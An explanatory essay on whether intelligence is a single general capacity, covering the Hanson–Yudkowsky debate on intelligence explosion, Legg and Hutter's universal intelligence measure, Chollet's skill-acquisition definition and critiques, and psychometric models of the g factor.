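Yudkowsky gave several other reasons in 2011 for thinking that powerful improvements in architecture remain to be found. One is the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. Another is how badly people reason. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards, each with a number on one side and a letter on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "every even number has a vowel on its back". If the cards show 4, 7, A and K, the right choice is the 4 and the K, because only these could break the rule. Most people get this wrong, despite having billions of neurons. Yudkowsky saw this and a hundred similar findings as signs that the human brain is very badly designed and leaves plenty of room for improvement.

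Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* that every mind must give up some accuracy for speed and lower cost. Future machines with cheaper computing will make fewer mistakes, he argued, but that is hardly a new insight about architecture. He also doubted that biases do people much harm in typical real choices.

The card puzzle supports Hanson in another way. People do much better when a rule of the same form is about something familiar, such as who is old enough to drink beer. A general logical ability should work about equally well on both versions, so the difference suggests that people often rely on methods tied to a particular subject. A machine with a real general ability might still far outperform us, but then humans are a weaker example of that ability than the comparison with apes implied.

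Yudkowsky also pointed to science. Chemists and biologists shared the experimental method, rather than each inventing a separate way of finding things out, and then quickly developed specialised skills. He argued that this was a "core trick" that produced knowledge in one field after another. Hanson answered that science needed a large enough community of people communicating with each other. He said that people had probably tried similar things many times before on too small a scale, and that their brains had not changed when science finally worked.

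That last point poses a problem for Yudkowsky's argument about architecture, since people learn the experimental method. It also poses one for Hanson, because if one learned method can speed up discovery in chemistry, biology and many other fields, then at least some improvements are very general. Hanson can reply that the method was worthless without thousands of people and instruments to apply it, as he says about most big insights.

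Yudkowsky observed that researchers trying to build general AI concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson replied that they were a small group, and that most AI researchers collected small insights instead. He added that universities discourage the large team projects needed to combine a lot of content, because small changes to a large project are hard to publish. Neither point is strong evidence, because researchers can be wrong about what will work.

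### One learning system or many evolved modules

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby describe the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". In their view, natural selection built one program for recognising faces, another for choosing a mate and so on, and learning mostly fills in details. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on an online forum, defends almost the opposite view, that genes supply a general learning system, a rough layout, a reward system and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns nearly everything else.

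The essay's best evidence comes from brains that receive unusual inputs. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. This region developed feature detectors like those in visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not quite as well as with the normal region. In 2011 Thaler and colleagues scanned blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening for echoes, and found that they processed the echoes largely in "visual" cortex. It is very unlikely that a module for this evolved. The genome is also far too small to specify each connection in the cortex. The main visual area alone has some 200 million neurons in a human, so genes specify a repeating pattern and experience shapes the rest.

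*Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* emphasises how specialised the brain is. The same regions do the same jobs in different people, and damage can remove one ability while sparing others. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had a patient who could describe a glove as a continuous surface with five "outpouchings" but could not recognise it. Damage to one region makes it hard for people to speak, though they can still understand speech, while damage to another leaves them speaking fluent nonsense. Even learned abilities can depend on specialised wiring. In one study of epilepsy patients, a neuron responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. This response must be learned, but cells of this kind don't appear in every part of the brain. According to the post, this suggests that the region where they appear is built for that kind of learning.

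Damage to an adult brain can show that its regions do different jobs, but not whether genes or experience gave them those jobs. Vision may end up in the same place in everyone because the nerves from the eyes arrive there, as the ferret experiments suggest. But swapping one sense for another doesn't show that the same tissue could learn grammar or planning equally well. The rewired ferrets' poorer sight might be due to crude surgery, or to some useful wiring that normal visual cortex has of its own. The brain probably has both a learning system of wide scope and a good deal of built-in specialisation, in proportions that these experiments can't measure.

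Yudkowsky's own theory was closer to the view that intelligence consists of specialised parts than to the idea of a universal learner. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, worked within Tooby and Cosmides's framework and described general intelligence as a system of interdependent, internally specialised processes. In 2011 he compared the brain's major systems to organs, noting that the body has one big heart rather than a hundred little ones. General ability can arise from specialised parts that work well together, but then there may be no single place to improve it. An engineer might have to improve ten or twenty major systems, far fewer than Hanson's thousands of modules but more than one general mechanism.

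If the universal learning view is right, it supports Yudkowsky in one respect, because a single learning system would be an obvious place to improve a mind. It also supports Hanson, because in the essay's account the built-in part is tiny compared with what the brain later learns, so nearly all of an adult's ability is content. And if the algorithms people reason with are learned, their mistakes may come from a lack of training rather than a badly designed brain, which removes some of Yudkowsky's evidence that the design could be much better.

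### How far and how fast the capacity could rise

Even if humans have a general capacity that chimpanzees lack, it doesn't follow that machines could have much more of it than humans. Hanson granted in the debate that "there is something that changed with humans", but denied this implied that just rearranging the architecture could produce minds billions of times smarter than ours. The step from ape to human might have been a gain that can happen only once.

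Yudkowsky set out this objection before answering it. Suppose the important step was from passing on no knowledge to passing on a little, and a population's score is its size multiplied by the share of its knowledge that it passes on. A thousand animals that pass on 1% score 10, which beats a hundred million that pass on nothing and score zero. But a thousand machines that pass on everything score only 1,000, while a hundred million humans who pass on 1% score a million. On these assumptions, humans could overtake the apes with a small improvement in sharing, but a small group of machines could not overtake humans even with a much larger one.

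Yudkowsky replied that if speech had already brought most of the gain, the printing press should not have made as much difference as it did. He thought it unlikely that such a young species was already 99% of the way across the threshold, when it might be only 10% or 0.03%. Machines could copy whole skills to each other, while people have to explain things in words.

Another possible threshold is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so nothing smarter is possible. This resembles the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky answers that this sort of generality is of little use in practice. An immortal person who couldn't understand linear algebra could in principle simulate John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape and would still not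 understand linear algebra.

These replies make it implausible that humans are exactly at the limit of intelligence, but they don't show how far above the human level that limit is. Yudkowsky's main positive evidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get to *Homo erectus*, so it showed no sign of running out of improvements on the way to humans. But he also thinks that selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over this period, which could have hidden the fact that improvements were getting harder to find. The evolutionary record also stops at the human level, so any estimate of what comes next is an extrapolation.

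How quickly a better learner could acquire knowledge is a separate problem. Hanson imagined giving some humans a better brain architecture and leaving them isolated in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them, because it has accumulated so much more knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would not be isolated, since it could download much of what people know from the internet. A better learner would then catch up quickly if most of humanity's useful knowledge is written down and can be learned by reading. It would take much longer if, as Hanson thinks, much of that knowledge comes only from practice and from many people trying things out.

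## Intelligence as efficiency at learning, and the denial of a single scale

How fast a better learner could catch up with people who know more depends partly on how much better at learning it can get. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a way to measure learning ability separately from what the learner already knows. Some researchers have tried to provide one by defining intelligence mathematically, while others think no single measure is possible. Many of these researchers don't fit on either side of the debate, since a person can believe in a general ability to learn but reject an intelligence explosion, or doubt that such an ability exists but expect progress to accelerate.

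### A score across all environments

The most ambitious definition comes from Legg and Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into an equation:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
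- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins strongly favour heads, a good agent notices this after a while and starts guessing two.

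There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, because they regard a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those numbers, but its next value is 58, which would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

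The weights give specialists very low scores. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, even a perfect result at chess would add only 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score, a number with 301 zeros after the decimal point. An agent that collects a reward of 0.1 in an environment of 10 bits adds about 0.0001. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. A learner that also remembers the previous step ranks higher, because it can discover patterns such as a reward for alternating between "up" and "down". One that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, favours the simpler ones and chooses the action with the best expected result.

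A fact about one environment adds almost nothing to this score, whereas an ability to pick up patterns adds a little in a great many environments. But the definition doesn't separate learning from knowledge, because it only takes account of behaviour. Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether the behaviour comes from a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of stored answers. In a version of the measure that gives less weight to later rewards, a finite table of AIXI's early moves would score almost as well as AIXI itself. The table would contain a vast amount of knowledge but learn nothing. It would also be far too large to build, so any real machine with a high score would have to learn.

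Legg and Hutter also left efficiency out on purpose. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. On their definition, a machine becomes more intelligent whenever it collects more reward across environments, whether through a better algorithm, more memory or more stored knowledge. Running faster doesn't count unless it leads to better choices, because the environment waits for each of the agent's actions.

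A more serious problem with the equation is that an environment's complexity depends on the "reference machine" that runs the programs, which is roughly the choice of programming language. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large, and a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter admitted that this could change the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

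Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score enormously. An environment might respond only to the agent's first move, giving the maximum reward forever after "left" and nothing forever after "right". Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts with "left" then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with "right" scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere. This includes AIXI, if it was built for a different reference machine and happens to start with "right". Under another reference machine, an agent that never does anything scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

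The machines in these proofs are contrived, and the two researchers themselves call them unnatural. The proofs don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would much change which agents count as intelligent. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for one based on how easily the machines can simulate each other, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Anyone who uses the equation therefore has to decide which environments matter most. They also can't calculate the result exactly, because no program can compute the complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

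### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Some critics cite the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready to argue that universal intelligence is impossible whatever the weights. These theorems imply that all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average across every possible problem.

For example, suppose a coin has come up heads three times. Of the sixteen possible sequences of four tosses, two begin this way, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If all sixteen are equally likely, a person who expects another head is as likely to be right as one who expects a tail. The same would be true after a thousand heads in a row, because nothing can be learned from experience when every sequence is equally likely.

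The real world isn't like that, since patterns in it usually continue. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote, compares several ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin that really has that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no opinion. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

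(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

so after four heads and no tails it expects another head with probability 5/6. Within a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it also copes with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can do more. Shown HTTHTTHTT, she soon becomes nearly certain that the next toss will be heads, while Laplace's rule only settles on a probability of about one third. Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI, would find any pattern that a short enough program can produce. Each of these learners is more general than the one before, and none of them loses much on a coin that really is fair.

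So the theorems don't rule out a general capacity. Legg and Hutter answered them more briefly by noting that their equation doesn't treat all environments as equally likely. But Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't show how far a practical machine could surpass people, because the best learner in it is as impossible to build as AIXI.

The theorems do show that every learner must start with some assumptions. Laplace's rule assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, and a person assumes that simple patterns tend to continue. These assumptions are very general, but they are about the world, so someone could reasonably call them knowledge. A mind without any such knowledge couldn't learn anything, so a general capacity independent of everything a system knows is impossible. A system might still have a few assumptions that help it learn almost everything else.

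### Skill gained per unit of knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) tried to separate intelligence from knowledge by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He objected to AI researchers' habit of measuring skill at games such as chess, because developers can raise a program's skill as far as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well also learns well, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer this about a program that was built to play it.

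Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The idea is an old one. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that people usually call children gifted for learning fast, not for being walking encyclopedias. Chollet's formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × sum over *C* of Prob(*C*) × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)]

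- θ is the skill that the system reaches on the task, and ω is the value of that skill.
- *C* is a course of training that leads to this skill, and Prob(*C*) is the chance that the system's training takes that course.
- *P*, for priors, is the share of the information in a good solution that the system has before training.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information that it receives during training, on the same scale.
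- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of a good solution that the system can't get from its starting state and the simplest answer to its training examples.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. Suppose a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "positive numbers are true". If −0.1 turns out to be true, the rule fails. A program that had kept its examples and compared each new number with the nearest one would have labelled −0.1 correctly. Tasks with surprises like this count for more, because a system can't do them just by repeating what worked in training.

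An invented example shows how the more skilled of two systems can be the less intelligent one. Two programs learn a new card game, and its generalisation difficulty is 0.3 for both. Program A starts with 60% of the information in a good strategy, receives another 40% through practice and reaches a skill of 90 out of 100. Program B starts with 10%, receives 20% and reaches a skill of 60. Leaving the value and the probability at 1, they score:

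A: 90 × 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 27

B: 60 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 60

Program A would win most games against B, but B is more than twice as intelligent by this definition. If both then took up a game that neither knew anything about, we would expect B to need less practice.

This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of efficient optimization, except that Chollet is concerned with how little information a system needs, and Yudkowsky with how little searching it needs to do. But Chollet rejects any absolute scale of intelligence and criticises Legg and Hutter for seeking one. He thinks that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and that the human range is a small part of what is possible. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest methods a computer could use when asked for the longest route. Chollet compares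 human minds to human bodies, which can swim the Channel and climb Everest but would fail almost everywhere else in the universe.

The division works only if somebody can distinguish the learning machinery from the knowledge. Chollet says that innate assumptions about how to learn *are* intelligence, whereas innate knowledge of the world is an advantage to correct for. He admits in a footnote that the line between them is subjective, because knowledge makes learning easier. The brain's navigation system could count as either. The formula doesn't separate the two, since *P* includes any useful information in the starting system, even in its learning algorithm. A doctor who learns quickly from case reports also gets no credit for the medical knowledge that helps her, since the formula divides by it.

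Others object that learning isn't all there is to intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) notes that a trained, deployed system that no longer learns has a learning efficiency of zero but surely not zero intelligence. Chollet would call such a system the product of an intelligent process. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to efficiency at acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles Chollet designed around his definition, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

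On Chollet's definition, a machine that reads the whole internet becomes more skilled, but it becomes more intelligent only if it can then get more skill from the same amount of information. This distinction is useful for the argument about self-improvement because it excludes gains that come just from more data. But Good's machine needs skill at designing machines, and a very inefficient learner might acquire that skill from enormous amounts of data. Such a machine could start a rapid rise in what AI can do while scoring badly on Chollet's measure.

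### Chollet's essay against an intelligence explosion

Two years before he published the definition, Chollet argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a machine couldn't raise its intelligence very far by redesigning its own mind. He used the no-free-lunch theorem to deny that there is any "general" intelligence, which was a mistake for the reasons above. In 2019 he himself wrote that the problems in our universe don't fit the theorem's average, but his other arguments don't depend on the theorem.

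Chollet's main argument was that intelligence is "situational". A mind works as part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing, other people and their tools. Chollet doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus would learn to control the body or survive for more than a few days. A person of great potential born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing and with very little to learn from. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely gain exceptional power or solve the great outstanding problems. Chollet concluded that "our environment, not our brain" is the bottleneck, so improving only the brain would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting more goods.

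He added that self-improvement is not new. Science produces tools that help to produce more science, but he argued that it advances at a roughly constant rate. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. Whenever one part of a system improves, other parts limit the overall gain.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky said that no serious defender of an intelligence explosion thinks a mind can work without an environment. He accepted that a mind needs some experience to master an octopus's body, but said this doesn't mean it needs a lot. An AI might do it in three days. People have learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, though neither played any part in their evolution. On the limited power of geniuses, he pointed out that even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, so we can learn little from the best member of a species about what a different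 kind of mind could do.

His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It started without any human games to learn from and within three days had surpassed everything people had worked out about Go. This is strong evidence that a machine doesn't always need human culture. But Go has a few exact rules, so the program could play against itself as many times as it needed to. A machine can't practise medicine or chip manufacturing in this way unless somebody can simulate patients or factories well enough. By Chollet's later definition, AlphaGo Zero gained its skill through a great deal of experience rather than through efficient learning. It succeeded anyway because experience is easy to generate in Go. How quickly a machine could master some other field may depend less on how efficiently it learns than on how easily it can practise.

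Yudkowsky also questioned the claim that brains are not a bottleneck. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments, and guessed that they might make progress fifty times as fast. The guess depends heavily on what share of research time is spent thinking. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for computers to finish experiments, thinking a thousand times faster will not quite double their speed. They could go fifty times faster only if waiting had taken up no more than about 2% of their time. Yudkowsky expected them to adapt by running smaller experiments, which would help if small experiments are informative enough.

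On growth, Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agreed that science had advanced at a steady rate in recent decades, but blamed human bureaucracy. He also pointed out that machines could copy their knowledge. Copying would remove the need for ever longer training, but discoveries themselves could still get harder to make.

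The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the essay's point that when individuals have changed history, it was rarely through intelligence alone. But he thought scientific progress had been accelerating because people use it to make more progress. Quantum physics helped engineers build better computers, for example, and computer simulations now help physicists. He also thought that a simulated population of quite average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough, but he expected progress to come instead from people continuing to use their tools to build better ones. He found "intelligence" an unhelpful notion for thinking about the dangers.

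Like Hanson, Barak sees the improvements as spread over many tools and people, but his position still leads to accelerating growth. Chollet's essay also treats the whole civilisation as what becomes more intelligent, but at a steady pace. For both Barak and Chollet, a machine that redesigned only its own mind would be improving one part of a much larger system. They disagree about whether the other parts will improve as quickly.

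### A ratio with an upper limit

Chollet has since given another reason to doubt that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet says that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than an unbounded quantity like height. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which brings smaller and smaller gains once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't like height but thinks Chollet's claim is mostly wrong.

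Chollet had already called intelligence "a conversion rate" in 2019, so the post adds only the emphasis on a limit. The limit is plausible, because nobody can learn more from evidence than it contains. Suppose a skill requires 1,000 bits of information that a learner lacks. A learner that takes in 1,250 bits before it masters the skill can save at most a fifth of them, while one that takes in 100,000 bits could become a hundred times as efficient. So the limit matters only if people are already close to it. In 2019 Chollet wrote that there was no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper bound, and the comparison with a ball doesn't provide a reason.

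Legg and Hutter's measure has a limit too, since no agent can outscore AIXI and no score can exceed 1. An agent that scores 0.6 can never double its score, let alone increase it exponentially. But such limits are a poor guide to how powerful an agent can become. If two equally efficient learners need a thousand pages to learn a subject, and one reads them in a second and the other in a month, the faster one will soon know far more. Machines can also have larger memories and make copies of themselves. Chollet's main formula leaves out speed and the efficient use of computing power, though he lists both as other kinds of efficiency that could be added. A machine might therefore reach the limit of intelligence in his sense and keep getting more capable for a long time.

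### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel go further and deny that there is any single quantity to raise. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and there is no correct way to sort them into types and decide how much each type counts. Someone could invent a model that gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, but another model, about as plausible, would always give a very different result.

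Some invented scores show the problem:

| | Mathematics | Reading | Handling objects | Plain average | Average with objects counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine A | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Machine B | 99 | 99 | 70 | 89.3 | 84.5 |

Machine A is more intelligent than the person by the plain average and less intelligent by the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be like this machine, combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways that people find strange. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people may be caught off guard if they wait for a machine with an ordinary human range of abilities before worrying about superhuman ones.

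They also warn against judging a system by one task. An image-recognition program can mislabel a picture that engineers have altered too slightly for people to notice. Such errors don't prove critics' claim that the program understands nothing, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack general intelligence. A high IQ test score also proves little about a machine, because the machine may lack the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people.

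If there is no correct scale, Bostrom's equation has no definite unit, and nobody can say whether intelligence is growing exponentially. But some comparisons don't depend on the scale. Machine B beats the person at all three tasks in the table, so it comes out ahead however one weights them. If a machine improved at every task that people care about, it would be more intelligent by any reasonable measure, even though nobody could say exactly how much more. The blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) similarly argues that an intelligence explosion only requires intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that all concepts do.

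An intelligence explosion might not require improvement at everything. Machine A could start one if it were good at designing AI systems and its weaknesses didn't get in the way. On the strange-intelligence view, though, we have no reason to assume the gains would spread evenly. A machine that made itself far better at programming might remain poor at running a laboratory or winning people's trust, unless those abilities depend on something programming also uses.

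## Whether correlated test scores show a general capacity

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. In 2011 Yudkowsky gave this as one reason to think that better mental machinery remains to be found. AI models show the same pattern, often more strongly. A general capacity would explain this pattern, but so would several other things.

### The general factor in people

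In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children with good grades in one school subject tended to have good grades in others. Later researchers found that scores on a great many different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern called the *positive manifold*. A correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one test doesn't help predict her score on another, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other score exactly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation between mental tests of about 0.45 to 0.50, and cites studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

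To extract such a factor, a statistician first puts all the scores on one scale, so that people vary equally on every test. She then looks for the weighted sum of scores on which people differ most, which is the first principal component. With ten unrelated tests, the best sum captures only a tenth of the variation, the same as any single test. With ten tests that rank everyone identically, it captures everything. If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, its share is

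(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

so ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give a share of 5.5 ÷ 10, or 55%. Factor analysis, the method Spearman developed, is slightly different because it sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to one test. It gives 50% in this example. The correlation between each test and the factor, which statisticians call the test's loading, is 0.71.

Psychologists call the result *g*, the general factor. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as verbal or spatial ability, and from what is specific to each test.

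The formula uses only the number of tests and their correlations. Any set of positively correlated tests will produce a general factor, whatever makes them correlate, so finding one adds no evidence for a general capacity beyond the correlations themselves.

### Fluid and crystallized ability

Raymond Cattell, another British psychologist, divided intelligence into two broad abilities: fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized ability, which is acquired knowledge and skill. A standard test of fluid ability is Raven's matrices, in which a person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and works out which pattern completes it. Psychologists often measure crystallized ability with vocabulary tests. Cattell's division is the closest that psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, comes to distinguishing a general capacity from knowledge.

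Fluid and crystallized ability are part of the positive manifold, so they correlate with each other. The strength of the correlation depends on the tests and on who takes them, but the average for mental tests, about 0.5, is a reasonable guide. At that level, one ability accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the other, so many people have much more of one than of the other.

Cattell's explanation was that people use fluid ability to learn, so those who have more of it end up knowing more. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of how minds get their knowledge. But scores on fluid ability tests also depend partly on knowledge, because people can learn ways of solving puzzles. *g* is also different from fluid ability, because it reflects whatever all the tests in a set, including vocabulary tests, have in common.

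### Modules that overlap

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind has a large number of elements, which he called "bonds", and that tests correlate because each draws on a sample of them. Two tests would correlate whenever their samples overlapped, even if no element was general.

Suppose a mind has 100 modules, and the quality of each varies from person to person independently of the others. Each test draws on 50 modules at random, and a person's score is the total quality of those modules.

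1. A module in the first test has a 50% chance of being in the second test too, so two tests share 25 modules on average.
2. Only the shared modules make the scores vary together. If each module contributes one unit of variance, the covariance of the two tests is 25 units.
3. Each test has 50 modules and therefore a variance of 50 units.
4. The expected correlation is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5.

With ten such tests, the first component explains about 55% of the variation, well within the range for real people. As Hanson noted in 2014, a common *g* factor would appear even if modules varied independently. Yet nobody in this example has a general capacity. Doubling the quality of one module would raise average performance by only 1%.

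Under Thomson's explanation, if each test draws at random on a given fraction of the modules, the expected correlation between two tests equals that fraction. In the earlier illustration of Hanson's argument, a mind had 1,000 modules and each task used 20 of them. Such tests would correlate at only 0.02, and the first component of ten tests would explain about 12% of the variation. For random sampling to match people's real scores, each test would have to use about half of the modules that vary, which is hard to believe of a vocabulary test.

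A correlation of 0.5 could also arise if each test used ten modules that all tests need and ten that no other test needs. The scores would look much like Thomson's, but doubling the ten common modules would raise every score by 50%, whereas doubling ten modules in Thomson's version would raise average performance by 10%. So independent modules can produce *g*, as Hanson says, but a few widely used ones may account for much of it.

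In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory*, which falls between these two versions. In this theory, answering a test question requires specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive attention processes, which keep a goal in mind and shut out distractions. Many tests draw on the attention processes, but no single process is necessary for every question. Conway and colleagues conclude that *g* is a result of the correlations, not their cause.

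In this theory, strength in one process can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of managing the attention part of a puzzle and a 90% chance of managing the spatial part. She needs both, so she solves 45% of such puzzles. With perfect spatial ability she would still solve only 50%, but if her chance on the attention part rose to 90%, she would solve 81%. According to the theory, attention limits performance in this way on many different tasks.

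This would give Yudkowsky much of what he needs, although the theory denies that there is a general ability. A machine with much better attention processes would do better on a wide range of problems, at least until something else limited its performance. But Conway and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists don't yet know exactly what these processes are or how they fit together.

### Abilities that help each other grow

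Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2006. Abilities might begin independently and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more explanations, for example, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of more words. This is the *mutualism* model, and van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, set it out with equations that ecologists use for species that benefit each other:

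growth of *xᵢ* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ* ÷ *Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* × sum over the other abilities *j* of (*Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ* ÷ *Kᵢ*)

- *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i*, and *aᵢ* is how fast it grows.
- *Kᵢ* is the level it would reach without help. Genes and environment set this limit.
- *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. If each of two abilities adds a quarter of its level to the other, a child whose limits are 15 and 15 ends up at 20 and 20, and a child whose limits are 30 and 15 ends up at 36 and 24. The second child finishes ahead in both abilities, although only one of her limits was higher. Across many children whose two limits vary independently and to the same degree, the final abilities correlate at about 0.47.

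Mutualism doesn't fully support either side of the debate about AI. On this account there is no general capacity to improve, as Hanson says, but improving one ability still improves others, by an amount that depends on the strength of the links between them. If the helping effects in the example were 1 or more, the two abilities would grow without limit, like a small intelligence explosion. In people the links seem to be much weaker. Van der Maas and colleagues can produce a positive manifold with only weak, scattered links, and they point out that gains in one ability usually carry over only a little, and mostly to related abilities.

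Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who took tests of vocabulary and matrix puzzles, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at the puzzles, and those who were better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted these changes better than a *g* model or Cattell's investment theory did. If the mutualism model is right, knowledge and fluid ability help each other grow. But the study was observational, so something else, such as better schooling, could have contributed to both.

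The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that if abilities come to correlate by strengthening each other, the correlations should be weaker in small children. He found instead that *g* was stable from age three. Van der Maas and Kan answered that his objection rests on a mistaken premise about the model. Test scores from one occasion may never settle the matter, because if all the strengthening effects are equal, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single general factor that affects every test equally.

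### The case for *g* as a cause

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who believed that *g* is a real cause, replied that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, though such tests should draw on few of Thomson's bonds. They also pointed to tests that ought to overlap but hardly correlate. For example, repeating a list of digits forwards seems to need many of the same processes as repeating it backwards, yet the two scores often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Defenders of sampling can also say that a test that looks simple in fact uses many processes, but if they can always appeal to hidden overlap, their explanation is hard to test.

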